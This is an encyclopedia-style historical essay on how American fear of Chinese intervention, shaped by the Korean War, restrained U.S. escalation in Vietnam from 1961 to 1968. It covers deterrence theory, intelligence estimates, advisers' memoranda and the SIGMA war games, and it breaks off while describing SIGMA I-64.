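# Fear of Chinese intervention as a limit on American escalation in Vietnam

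## The war, the two powers and how deterrence works

In the Vietnam War, a communist insurgency and North Vietnam, which China and the Soviet Union supplied, fought the South Vietnamese government and the United States for control of South Vietnam. The United States sent combat troops in 1965 and withdrew the last of them in 1973. It had the strongest armed forces in the world, and North Vietnam was a small, mostly agricultural country. Yet the United States never invaded North Vietnam, and from 1965 to 1968 it raised the bombing there in small steps, with pauses in between. One reason was American leaders' fear that pressing North Vietnam too hard would bring China into the fighting, as had happened in Korea in 1950.

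American restraint is puzzling because China was so much weaker than the United States. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's failed campaign of crash industrialisation in the late 1950s, had wrecked the economy and caused a famine. Walton (2002), in *Washington Deterred*, estimates that it killed some thirty to sixty million people. The Soviet Union had cut off its aid in 1960. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were filled with conscripts who had no combat experience, and the PLA abolished its ranks in June 1965, as American troops were arriving in Vietnam in large numbers. China did not explode its first atomic device until 16 October 1964. Walton thinks Washington was far too cautious, but he finds that fear of China played an important part in every American decision on escalation.

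Kort (2017), in *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*, puts President Lyndon Johnson's domestic programme first among the limits on American escalation and the wish to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war second. Kort also gives figures for the bombing carried out under these limits. American and allied aircraft dropped about eight million tons of bombs on Indochina, about half of them on South Vietnam, the country they were defending, and only some 880,000 tons on North Vietnam. Part of that imbalance arose because most of the ground fighting took place in the South, so the tonnage alone cannot show how much the fear of China mattered.

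### The war in outline

The Geneva agreements of 1954, which ended France's colonial war in Indochina, divided Vietnam at the 17th parallel and put a demilitarized zone along the line. Ho Chi Minh's communists governed the north from Hanoi as the Democratic Republic of Vietnam (DRV). Ngo Dinh Diem's anti-communist government, backed by the United States, ruled the south from Saigon. The agreements called for elections in 1956 to reunite the country, but these never took place. By the end of the decade the southern communists, whom their enemies called the Viet Cong, had returned to armed struggle.

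According to the CIA's *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War*, Hanoi and Beijing seem not to have expected in 1958–59 that the American commitment to Saigon would grow to the point of air strikes on the North. Chinese concern rose along with American military support for Saigon, and by 1964 Beijing was stressing the interests it shared with Hanoi.

Bombing North Vietnam made sense only if Hanoi could call off the fighting in the South, so it mattered a great deal in Washington how much of the insurgency was Hanoi's doing. Hanoi's part was large, and it grew. According to Kort, infiltrators from the North already formed the base of the Viet Cong's armed forces in 1963. Radchenko describes in *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split* how a plenum of the ruling party in Hanoi made the armed uprising in the South its formal policy that December. In 1964, regular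 North Vietnamese units followed down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of routes mostly through Laos.

In Saigon, meanwhile, a group of generals overthrew and killed Diem in November 1963, and South Vietnam went through seven governments in 1964 alone. After a Viet Cong attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965, Johnson ordered reprisal raids on the North. In the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* traces how these reprisals became a sustained campaign of rising intensity. The campaign, named Rolling Thunder, ran from March 1965 to the end of October 1968. The first Marines landed at Da Nang within days of its start.

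The campaign was based on graduated pressure, the theory that raising military force in small steps, with pauses, would make the enemy give in before a wider war started. Within about a year, some 201,000 American troops were in South Vietnam and the bombing had spread to nearly all of the North. *Trial by Force*, a 1969 State Department study in the National Security Archive, records that the bombing still left out Hanoi, the port of Haiphong, the strip along the Chinese border and certain major industrial targets. North Vietnam did not give in. American troops left under the Paris agreement of January 1973, and North Vietnamese forces took Saigon in April 1975.

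### A capital near the border

North Vietnam bordered China along its whole northern edge, and Hanoi was only about a hundred miles from the border by rail. The CIA's *Dong Dang-Hanoi Rail Line Choke Points* describes the line from Hanoi to the border town of Dong Dang as one of the main transport links between the two countries. China had at one time also sent goods by rail through the Hanoi area to Kunming, in its own southwest, according to the CIA's *Transportation, Logistics, and Military Activity China-North Vietnam Border Area*. An American attack on North Vietnam's railways was therefore an attack on the supply line from China, and it brought the bombing closer to Chinese territory.

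The same routes could carry an army south. An undated top-secret paper on Chinese capabilities, reproduced by History Commons, names Nanning–Lang Son–Hanoi as the main invasion route into Indochina and estimates that the road could support 240,000 men, and other routes at least 60,000 more. By January 1966 American intelligence placed about 317,000 Chinese troops in the military region next to North Vietnam and another 151,000 in the region to its west, according to *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*. George Ball, the State Department's second-ranking official, also passed on the Pacific Command's judgment that roads and railways, not the number of soldiers, limited the size of a Chinese invasion.

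However, geography gave China less reason to fight than these numbers suggest. Walton points out that Beijing, the industrial heartland and most military bases lay far from the Vietnamese border. American troops in Hanoi, though close to China, would not have been near anything vital to its government.

### Who decided

Johnson made the decisions in Washington. His secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, did the most to devise graduated pressure. Dean Rusk was secretary of state. McGeorge Bundy was the national security adviser, and his older brother William ran East Asian policy at the State Department. Ball was the dissenter in this small, civilian group. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on William Bundy's 42-page paper on Vietnam, drafted in October 1964, shows that it went to Rusk, McNamara, Ball and McGeorge Bundy. Intelligence about China also reached the president. In February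 1965 McGeorge Bundy sent him the estimate *Communist Reactions to Possible US Actions* (1965), in the State Department's edition, and a companion estimate. Bundy remarked that the two papers supported Johnson's wish to act in a "measured and fitting way".

The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, wanted to use more force and to use it sooner. In January 1964 they urged McNamara to make victory the goal, bomb the North and mine its ports. Kort, following the historian H. R. McMaster, argues that McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs until 1964, kept the other chiefs' views from the president. Historians disagree about whether the chiefs could have achieved more by objecting openly.

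Premier Zhou Enlai and Foreign Minister Chen Yi voiced many of China's warnings to the United States, but Mao, the chairman of the Communist Party, had the last word. Americans trying to predict what China would do therefore had to predict largely what Mao would do. In Radchenko's account, the Soviet prime minister, Aleksey Kosygin, came to Beijing in February 1965 to propose joint help for Hanoi, and Zhou readily agreed to move Soviet weapons across China by rail. A day or two later Mao told Kosygin that the quarrel between their countries would last ten thousand years, and ended any prospect of common action.

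### Deterrence by a weaker power

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect to lose more than they gain. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, sets out the standard distinctions in a chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (Osinga and Sweijs, eds., 2021). A state can deter by denial, making an attack likely to fail, or by punishment, threatening harm that outweighs whatever the attack wins. A Chinese army in North Vietnam would have done both, by standing in the way of a conquest and by drawing the United States into a long and bloody land war in Asia.

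Direct deterrence is a state's effort to discourage an attack on itself. Extended deterrence is an effort to discourage an attack on another state, as China tried to do for North Vietnam. Mazarr considers extended deterrence harder. An attacker will expect a country to defend its own territory but may well doubt that it will fight for an ally. The protector also usually has to send its forces a long way. China did not have this second problem because it bordered North Vietnam, whereas American forces had to cross an ocean.

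Deterrence depends on credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry out the threat. The target must believe that the threatener has both the capability and the will to do so. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that the target must also believe it will be safe if it holds back. If Johnson had thought China would attack whatever he did, he would have had no reason to spare Hanoi.

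Threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener too. In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (reprinted by RAND as Ellsberg 1968), Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, listed four ways around this problem. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational. China's record made its threats easier to believe, since it had already fought the Americans in Korea from a weaker position. Mazarr reports that scholars have largely given up the idea that a general reputation for toughness deters, though some studies find that recent dealings with the same adversary do matter.

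The weaker side also does not have to be able to win. Mazarr argues that ruling out a quick, easy victory is often enough, and he names the United States in Vietnam as a dominant power that did not use its full strength. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that a credible threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener, contrary to common belief. A war between China and the United States would probably have done China more damage, but Johnson's concern was whether the damage to the United States would outweigh the benefit of escalating in Vietnam.

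### The break-even probability

A short piece of arithmetic makes this exact. Suppose that an escalation is worth G to the attacker if everyone else stays out. Suppose also that the escalation brings in a third party with probability p, and that the third party's entry costs the attacker C. The attacker can then expect, on average, to come out ahead by

G − p × C

This is positive only if G is greater than p × C, which means p must be less than G/C. The fraction G/C is the break-even probability, the chance of intervention above which escalation is not worthwhile. A larger C lowers this probability, so a terrible enough war can deter even when it is unlikely. A third party can strengthen deterrence by making its entry look more likely, which raises p, or more damaging, which raises C. If the attacker values its prize so highly that G exceeds C, the break-even probability is above one and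 no threat of intervention will stop it.

The idea predates the escalation in Vietnam. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) describes a government choosing between launching a nuclear attack and waiting, knowing that the enemy may strike if it waits. Ellsberg's "critical risk" is the probability of an enemy strike at which the two choices look equally good. Waiting is the risky choice in his problem, whereas acting was the risky choice in Vietnam, but the critical risk is calculated the same way, as the advantage of the risky choice if nothing goes wrong divided by the loss if something does. Ellsberg also pointed out that when the deterred act looks only slightly worse than restraint, a small change in circumstances or a small misjudgment can tip the decision, so deterrence is more reliable when the gap is wider.

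He called such a scheme at most "a machine for asking useful questions". Applying it to Vietnam raises several such questions but cannot settle them.

Nobody in Washington knew p, the probability that a given escalation would bring China in. Ball told Johnson in January 1966 that there was clearly a threshold for Chinese intervention, but that nobody knew where it lay "even within wide margins of error". Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes how many people, when the odds are this uncertain, act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. A president who chooses this way will turn down some escalations that would be worthwhile on his best estimate, so a threatener may gain by staying vague.

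An unknown threshold also makes gradual escalation more dangerous than it feels. If China is certain to intervene at one of five steps, and each is equally likely to be the one, the first step carries a risk of one in five. As long as China stays out, the risk rises to one in four at the second step and one in three at the third, until intervention is certain at the fifth. But a leader who sees four steps go unanswered may conclude that there is no threshold. Which conclusion is right depends on how sure the leader was at the start that China would fight at all. Ball was sure, and he warned Johnson against taking China's inaction so far as proof that it would stay out.

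G was also in doubt. Ball believed that bombing the North could not win the war, and he cited an intelligence finding that attacks on Haiphong harbour, fuel stocks or power stations would not critically affect the fighting in the South. If so, G was close to zero and even a slight risk of war with China was too much. Johnson's domestic programme was another reason for restraint, since a bigger war would have hurt him at home even if China had done nothing. This makes the case harder to judge, because a leader who holds back out of fear looks the same from the outside as one who holds back because there is little to gain.

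The largest omission is that C has no obvious upper limit. War with China might have brought in the Soviet Union, which had a defence pact with Beijing, and might have ended in the use of nuclear weapons. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram models how a conventional war can accidentally become nuclear, a risk that depends partly on how long the fighting lasts. Ball had a looser version of this worry. He recalled in an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he had told Johnson each American move would prompt another from the enemy, until the president was "riding a tiger".

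The historian Marc Trachtenberg distrusts talk of impersonal forces spiralling out of control because, in his view, it lets politicians escape responsibility for what they chose to do. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* discusses this view. Later events give him some support. Ball had predicted that sustained bombing would more than likely lead to war with China, probably within six to nine months. Johnson resumed the bombing at the end of January 1966 and continued it for more than two years without war with China.

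## Korea, 1950–1953, and the lessons Washington drew

The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, when communist North Korea invaded South Korea across the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the peninsula since 1945. President Harry Truman sent American forces, which fought under a United Nations mandate and the command of General Douglas MacArthur. Truman also ordered the Seventh Fleet into the strait between China and Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had fled after losing the Chinese civil war to Mao. On 15 September MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, behind the North Korean army, which then collapsed. South Korea was nearly safe, and Truman had to decide whether to go on and destroy North Korea, which borders China along the Yalu River.

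Truman authorised the crossing of the 38th parallel on 27 September. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, reconstructs from American archives what officials knew at the time. On 8 September the CIA had counted 210,000 Chinese troops in Manchuria, the region across the Yalu, and told Truman that China was well able to intervene. Later that month military intelligence heard that the Chinese were clearing civilians from the river bank to hide military activity there. Truman's order therefore allowed MacArthur to go north only if neither China nor the Soviet Union had entered the war or was expected to.

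### Zhou's message

Beijing and Washington had no diplomatic relations, so Zhou Enlai sent his warning through the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, whom he summoned on the night of 2–3 October. The warning is milder than its reputation in the Chinese text of their talk, the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950). Zhou said that if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, China could not look on and would *guan*, a verb that can mean taking charge of a matter or merely concerning oneself with it. He did not mention sending an army. Panikkar brought up reports that South Korean soldiers had already crossed. Zhou had seen similar reports, and said one did not make clear whether the troops were South Korean or American. When Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while his own government would need eighteen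 to do anything useful, Zhou answered that this was the Americans' affair.

The version that reached Washington was blunter. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies on 5 October that China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The published Chinese text contains no such exemption. Panikkar may have inferred it from Zhou's stress on American troops, or the Chinese editors may have left something out. Either way, American officials now had a definite threshold, and they could stay below it by letting only South Korean troops cross the parallel.

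A few State Department officials wanted to heed Zhou Enlai's warning that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. On 3 October 1950 U. Alexis Johnson, of the office for Northeast Asia, wrote that Zhou was probably bluffing, but perhaps not entirely, and proposed sending only South Koreans north. The China office, under O. Edmund Clubb, held that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". Their superiors decided to go ahead, and American troops crossed the parallel within a week.

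### Why Washington did not believe it

Officials in Washington knew that China had enough soldiers to intervene but doubted that it had the will. Much of that doubt came from a chain of reasoning that Ovodenko finds throughout the records. Most officials saw Beijing as an instrument of Moscow, so they believed China would fight only if the Soviet Union wanted it to, and the Soviet Union would want that only if it was ready for a world war. Moscow plainly was not ready, since Soviet diplomats made only a perfunctory protest when American aircraft attacked a Soviet airfield in the Far East. Officials concluded that China would stay out, and their reasoning was sound except for the premise that Beijing was Moscow's instrument.

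Officials also relied on their own view of what China stood to gain or lose. Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought a Chinese attack would be "sheer madness", since the Chinese would suffer terrible losses and the United States had assured them that it meant them no harm. CIA analysts thought the best moment for intervention had passed once the North Korean army was beaten. Many officials also distrusted Panikkar and thought India was biased against American policy. Zhou said in a public speech that China would not tolerate foreign aggression, but the CIA (1950) observed on 6 October that he had made many of the same remarks before. Others had read passages of the speech as a plan to occupy North Korea or invade Indochina, but the CIA's analysts thought they pointed to "less drastic actions".

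Ovodenko shows that senior officials became steadily more worried about Chinese intervention between early September and mid-October 1950, whereas older accounts describe a government that stopped listening to warnings. Oddly, their instructions to MacArthur became more permissive over the same period. In late September, the mere expectation of Chinese entry was a reason not to go north. On 9 October, the Joint Chiefs sent him a new instruction that dealt only with China and told him to keep fighting if Chinese troops appeared, as long as he saw a "reasonable chance of success".

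China's foreign ministry declared on 10 October that the Chinese people could not "stand idly by". Wilkinson (1950), in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the news had caused a flurry in the colony's gold market but had not changed the general opinion there that China would stay out. Truman asked MacArthur about the danger of Chinese intervention when they met on Wake Island on 15 October. MacArthur replied that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu, and that without air cover they would be "slaughtered".

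### The Chinese offensive and the truce

Mao's colleagues had already debated intervention at a Politburo meeting on 4 and 5 October. They disagreed sharply until General Peng Dehuai spoke in favor and persuaded the others. According to commonprogram.science, Mao then gave Peng ten days to prepare and set 15 October as a provisional date. The main force began to cross the Yalu on 19 October, the day the North Korean capital, Pyongyang, fell to MacArthur's troops. Beijing called its soldiers the Chinese People's Volunteers, which allowed it to fight the United States without declaring war.

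Estimates of how many Chinese troops took part in the early crossings into Korea vary widely. The American army's official history, reproduced in Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, gives about 80,000 men by 1 November, more than two-thirds of whom had been in Manchuria near the border since July. Ovodenko puts the force that crossed at more than 300,000, and Wawro, in *An Unwinnable War*, writes that Mao sent an army of 300,000. The American figure may be lower because the Chinese moved at night and hid by day, which made them hard to see.

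MacArthur had at first reserved the far north for South Korean units, the one precaution he took that resembled Alexis Johnson's advice. Korean War Online records that in October he moved the limit for other troops up to a line that came within 40 miles of Manchuria, and on 24 October he dropped it altogether. The next day the Chinese attacked South Korean units, and at the start of November they mauled an American regiment at Unsan. Then they withdrew into the hills. Walton thinks this first attack was probably a warning. Chinese commanders also had military reasons to pull back, since they were short of supplies and hoped to draw MacArthur further north, and he did continue to advance.

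Diplomats tried once more to reassure China. Holmes (1950), in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Holmes) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Britain's representative in Beijing told a Chinese vice foreign minister on 22 November that UN forces would respect the frontier. The British diplomat also suggested a demilitarized zone in North Korea. When the vice minister asked whether this was an official proposal, the diplomat said it was only a personal view.

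MacArthur opened what he expected to be the final offensive on 24 November. The Chinese struck the American Eighth Army in the west the following night, and on 27 November they attacked the Marines and soldiers around the Chosin Reservoir in the east. The Eighth Army fled south in one of the longest retreats in American history. The troops at Chosin fought their way to the coast and inflicted severe losses on a much larger Chinese force. Seoul fell to the communists in January 1951, and the Americans retook it in March.

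The front then settled near the 38th parallel, where it stayed through two years of truce talks. Truman refused to bomb China or use nuclear weapons. The armistice of 27 July 1953 left Korea divided roughly where it had been before the war. About 36,000 Americans had died, most of them after China intervened. As Walton rightly stresses, the United States had achieved its original purpose of saving South Korea. But in October 1950 it had been about to win much more, and trying to do so prolonged the war by nearly three years.

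### Why Mao intervened

The fullest explanation a Chinese leader gave an American for intervening in Korea came in early 1972, when Zhou spoke with Alexander Haig, a general on President Nixon's staff. According to Haig's account, which Walton quotes, Zhou said the Chinese leaders had feared a pincer attack on Beijing, with American armies advancing from Korea while Chiang's troops landed on the mainland under the Seventh Fleet's protection. Haig thought such an operation was quite possible. Beijing was only four hundred miles by air from the North Korean frontier, and Chiang had half a million men whom the Americans had recently rearmed. Truman had no such plan and did not want a land war with China, but Mao had no reliable way of knowing that.

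Zhou was speaking as his government courted Washington, and he had good reason to present the intervention as self-defence. However, some evidence from the time supports his account. On 9 October 1950 Philip Jessup, Acheson's ambassador-at-large, wrote to Acheson that the Chinese probably feared just this, an American invasion of Manchuria combined with a landing by Chiang in the south. British officials had also suggested that Beijing saw American troops north of the parallel as a threat to its regime.

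Chen (1994) argues in *China's Road to the Korean War* that border security is too narrow an explanation. Mao also saw the war as a chance to keep the revolution's momentum going at home and restore China's standing abroad. His motives matter for judging Zhou's warning. A halt at the parallel might have kept China out if Mao mainly wanted to keep American troops away from Manchuria. But if he wanted a victory over the Americans for its own sake, China might have intervened anyway, and Zhou's threshold was partly a justification prepared in advance. The heated Politburo debate suggests that Chinese leaders had mixed reasons and that the decision was closer than it later looked.

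### "No more Koreas"

The memory of October 1950 soon affected how governments read Chinese statements about Indochina. In February 1951 Penfield (1951), an American diplomat in London, reported that British officials were inclined to dismiss Zhou's latest message as propaganda but were uneasy because he might again mean what he said. Chinese troops were gathering on the border with Vietnam, where France was fighting Ho Chi Minh's Viet Minh.

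Washington faced the question directly in the spring of 1954. The Viet Minh, with Chinese guns and advisers, had surrounded a French garrison of more than ten thousand men at Dien Bien Phu, in the northwest of Vietnam. France asked for help, and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured an American bombing strike on the besiegers. On 3 April, President Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, took the matter to congressional leaders, including Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate. The leaders wanted no more Koreas in which the United States supplied nine-tenths of the men, and they insisted that Britain and other allies join in.

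Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, had rallied the Eighth Army in Korea after its retreat, and he opposed going into Indochina at all. In a paper that April, the Army estimated that victory would take seven American divisions if France withdrew and China stayed out, and twelve if China came in. It cautioned that no one could plan on China staying out. Many officers who had served in Korea shared Ridgway's view, and wanted either no land war in Asia or one without the limits imposed in Korea.

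Britain refused to take part, Eisenhower would not act without allies, and the garrison at Dien Bien Phu surrendered on 7 May 1954. Fear of China was one of several obstacles to American intervention. Eisenhower did not want to be seen fighting for French colonial rule, and many of his advisers doubted that an air strike could save the garrison. Korea influenced the debate in more than one way, since the congressmen complained chiefly that the United States had borne the burden alone there, while Ridgway's staff was concerned with how many Chinese soldiers American forces might face.

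### Two warnings to Johnson

Ten years later, TIME's *We Will Be Far Better Off Facing the Issue* described a fear of confronting China that pervaded policy on Vietnam as it had once pervaded policy on Korea. Johnson, now president, spoke of coming to grips "with 700 million Chinese". Even MacArthur, in his last years, had urged him never to fight on the Asian mainland. Wawro writes that Korea was foremost in Johnson's mind as he weighed sending troops in 1965. The war had wrecked Truman's presidency, and Johnson feared that a Chinese intervention would take the money for his domestic programme.

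George Ball discussed Korea in a long memorandum of 5 October 1964, mainly to argue that Vietnam was a different kind of war and that the success in saving South Korea was no guide to what would happen in Saigon. In Korea the United States had acted under a UN mandate, with troops from many countries, to defend a stable government and a population that was still ready to fight. A hundred thousand soldiers had invaded across a recognised border, which gave the American response a clear legal basis. South Vietnam had a chaotic government and a people worn out by nearly twenty years of war, and the enemy was infiltrating slowly.

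On China, however, Ball thought Korea was a good guide. He expected Hanoi to answer American bombing by sending more of its army south. The United States would then have to send ground troops, and the further the fighting went, the more likely China was to join it. If China did, he warned, the pressure to use nuclear weapons would be greater than in Korea, because the American public would not accept the same restraint twice. Ball gave the paper to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, but persuaded none of them. Johnson did not see it until early 1965.

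Vice President Hubert Humphrey wrote to Johnson ten days after the attack on Pleiku in February 1965. Lawrence's *The Prisoner of Events in Vietnam* prints much of the text. Humphrey urged the president not to underestimate China and "repeat the mistake of the Korean War". He argued that if the bombing moved further north, American pilots would probably meet Chinese fighters flying from bases across the border. Beijing could not remain a great power in Asia if it let its air force be destroyed, he reasoned, so it would retaliate on the ground in South Vietnam. Washington would then have to decide whether to bomb Chinese airfields and nuclear installations. If it bombed them, Humphrey saw a good chance that the Soviet Union would honour its treaty with China.

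In this sequence, a big war can develop without either side choosing it. A clash in the air puts China's prestige at stake, and each government then finds it harder to stop than to go on. In 1950, by contrast, Mao made a deliberate decision in advance to intervene. The danger of unplanned escalation also meant that keeping American troops out of North Vietnam would not be enough, because bombing alone could set it off.

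The memorandum was mostly about domestic politics. Humphrey wrote that Americans had understood the reasons for the Korean War far better than they understood Vietnam, yet by 1952 they would no longer support fighting the Chinese in Korea. He told Johnson that cutting losses would carry the least political risk in 1965, just after a landslide election. Lawrence finds no definitive evidence that Johnson read the memorandum, though Bill Moyers, an aide, later said he had given it to Johnson. Johnson shut Humphrey out of most discussions of Vietnam for about a year.

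### Did the Korean analogy cause anything?

Ball and Humphrey wanted less war than Johnson chose, while most of the officials who cited Korea favoured fighting. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong offers an explanation for both positions in *Analogies at War* (1992), arguing that leaders use historical analogies to think through their policies, not merely to sell them. An analogy helps leaders define the situation, judge the stakes and find a remedy, then assess whether the remedy would succeed, whether it would be right and what dangers it would carry.

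With Korea in mind, an official in 1965 would find reasons for war in the first five tasks. The official would see North Vietnam attacking its southern neighbour, as North Korea had done, and would believe that if the attack succeeded, others would follow, so the United States should meet it with force. Force had worked in 1950, and defending the victim was just. Only the last task, looking for dangers, gave a reason to hold back, because China might intervene. Such an official would want to enter the war but avoid anything that looked like an attempt to destroy North Vietnam.

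In terms of the break-even arithmetic, memories of Korea made saving South Vietnam seem more valuable, but also raised estimates of how likely and how damaging Chinese intervention would be. The first effect favoured American intervention, and the second counted only against steps that might provoke China. Khong uses these effects to explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing over a rapid, heavy air attack, and why he sent troops in July 1965 without calling up the reserves or putting the country on a war footing. A general commitment to containing communism would have been consistent with the harsher options too.

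Sceptics such as the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. suspect that policymakers decide on other grounds and then search the past for a parallel that supports them. Johnson had ample other reasons to want a limited war, above all his domestic programme, and Korea was a respectable precedent to cite.

Khong bases his answer on declassified records and interviews with the officials. The officials invoked Korea in private, where they had no public to persuade, as well as in speeches. They also held on to the analogy after Ball had laid out its faults, as psychologists would expect of people who take in new information through a pattern they already have. Gavan Duffy, another political scientist, later objected that Khong's book gives too little weight to structure, the larger circumstances that constrain leaders. Khong (2002) replied in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*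 that Duffy had failed to judge the book by the outcomes it set out to explain.

The argument from private use is weaker than it looks, because officials also have to persuade one another. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy wrote Johnson a private memorandum arguing that the United States was not repeating France's experience in Vietnam, the parallel Ball preferred. A better point in Khong's favour is that Korea was an awkward choice for anyone who only wanted to justify a war, since it reminded listeners of the disaster on the Yalu. Some of these men also had personal memories of it. Dean Rusk was in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department in October 1950, and on the 14th, five days before the Chinese crossed the river, he noted that a Chinese declaration of war was "not impossible (though improbable)".

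## Planning to strike the North, 1961–1964

### The settlement in Laos

American officials weighed the risk of war with China first over Laos and later over bombing North Vietnam. Laos borders both China and North Vietnam. By the end of 1960, North Vietnamese troops were moving into Laos to take control of what became the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and they fought alongside the Laotian communists, the Pathet Lao. In the Hoover Institution's panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024), Vietnam War historian Mark Moyar said that Eisenhower, on leaving office, described Laos to John Kennedy as perhaps the most important place in the world. Eisenhower had refused to act in Indochina without allies in 1954, but he now advised Kennedy to send troops even if no ally would join.

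Kennedy came close to intervening in Laos in the spring of 1961, but his generals presented it as a very large undertaking. On 29 April General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, told senior officials that the United States could not win a conventional war in Southeast Asia. Decker said that if it went in, it should go in to win, which meant bombing Hanoi and China and perhaps using nuclear weapons. On this advice, even a modest landing in Laos might lead to war with China. An intelligence paper, *Probable Communist Reactions to Certain US Courses of Action* (1961), had already covered the likely communist response to American moves in Laos. By June 1962, *Communist Reactions to Additional US Courses of Action in Laos* (1962) also covered action against North Vietnam.

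Kennedy negotiated instead. The diplomat Averell Harriman persuaded him that a coalition of communists and non-communists could keep Laos neutral, and in July 1962 fourteen governments, including China's, signed an agreement on Laotian neutrality at Geneva. Moyar gives a different reason for Kennedy's restraint, the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, which turned him against the advice of the CIA and the military. The two reasons are hard to separate, because Kennedy had just been misled about a small invasion and had good cause to doubt any assurance that China would stay out of a larger one.

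The coalition soon broke down, and North Vietnamese troops kept coming through Laos. Still, Washington now had an example of a settlement on China's border that Beijing had signed, and in November 1964 at least one senior CIA officer proposed a similar one for Vietnam.

### Estimating what China would do

Walt Rostow, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, was the leading civilian advocate of bombing North Vietnam. According to a CIA-published history of the agency's part in Vietnam policy, he reasoned in late 1963 that Hanoi would not want to lose the industry it had built, and would fear that American attacks might drive it into "virtual vassalage" to China. He also thought that Beijing and Moscow, afraid of a wider war, might prefer to calm things down. His plan thus treated China as partly an asset, because the North Vietnamese had their own reasons to fear Chinese help.

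Robert Johnson, a member of Rostow's own staff, led an interagency group that studied bombing the North and finished its work on 1 March 1964. The group concluded that bombing was unlikely to make Hanoi call off the war in the South, if Hanoi even could. At best it would give Saigon more time. If it failed, the United States would be worse off than if it had never tried, because it would be more deeply committed. The CIA's historian found no sign that Rostow told Rusk of this conclusion.

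That March, the Joint Chiefs estimated that China could keep thirteen divisions supplied in Southeast Asia during the dry season and could use about 400 fighters and 125 light bombers. They judged a large-scale Chinese entry unlikely. At ten to twelve thousand men each, thirteen divisions come to about 150,000 men, half the force that Ovodenko believes crossed the Yalu in 1950. That was enough to turn a bombing campaign into a major ground war, so the chiefs' confidence rested on their reading of China's intentions rather than its capabilities.

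*Probable Consequences of Certain US Actions with Respect to Vietnam and Laos* (1964), a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies issued on 25 May, gave the fullest assessment of China's intentions. The analysts had to assume a campaign of mainly air and naval action, rising from reconnaissance and threats to strikes on a growing list of targets in the North. The United States would not attack cities, and would tell Hanoi, Beijing and Moscow that its aims were limited. The analysts expected China to threaten intervention, move sizable forces to the border and offer anti-aircraft units, and thought it might also give North Vietnam some aircraft. They did not expect China to commit its own air force at that stage, but did not rule it out.

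The estimate described two ways in which Chinese ground troops might enter the war. They might respond to large American or South Vietnamese ground units moving well into North Vietnam or the communist-held parts of northern Laos. Alternatively, Chinese aircraft might join the fighting, the Americans would bomb their bases in China, and the PLA would respond on the ground. Humphrey's memorandum of February 1965 describes much the same sequence. Short of these events, the analysts thought there would "probably not be high risk" of ground intervention.

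The analysts had solid reasons for judging the risk of Chinese intervention "not high". China had troubles at home and with Moscow, its air force was obsolescent and deteriorating, and it worried about Chiang and even India. Beijing was also fairly content with how the insurgencies were going, and Hanoi would probably not ask for Chinese ground troops unless it thought its regime was at stake. But the phrase "not high" would have given little help to a president trying to compare the risk with a break-even probability. The analysts also saw a difficulty in the campaign they had been told to assume. Hanoi would understand at first that American aims were limited, but would believe this less as the attacks went on and grew heavier.

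Preparing for a Chinese attack had a similar drawback. On the same day as the estimate, McNamara told Johnson that planning for any action against North Vietnam must allow for committing at least seven American divisions to Southeast Asia. Two days later, a draft by the CIA's Office of National Estimates objected that such a deployment would suggest a war for the survival of the North Vietnamese regime, which Washington wanted to deny. A State Department scenario of 23 May had already proposed considering nuclear weapons if China entered in force. In September, the Pacific Command issued a plan for limited war against China, North Korea and North Vietnam. According to an account reproduced by the Nautilus Institute, the plan included an annex on nuclear operations.

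### The SIGMA war games

The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of war games called SIGMA from 1962 to 1967. Teams of officials sat in separate rooms, each playing the government of a different country. They received a scenario and wrote down their political and military moves. A control team of experts judged the results, updated the scenario and asked for another round. The first game, in 1962, was about Laos. According to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024), the players on the communist side said afterwards that they had aimed to win even if it took years, whereas the American team had seemed to aim only to avoid losing.

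The war game SIGMA I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April 1964. According to the archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, it had three teams of about fifteen players and two moves, and its umpires relied on judgment instead of fixed rules. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a third China. In *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor*, Bundy (1964) put Michael Forrestal, a White House aide on Vietnam, on the China team.

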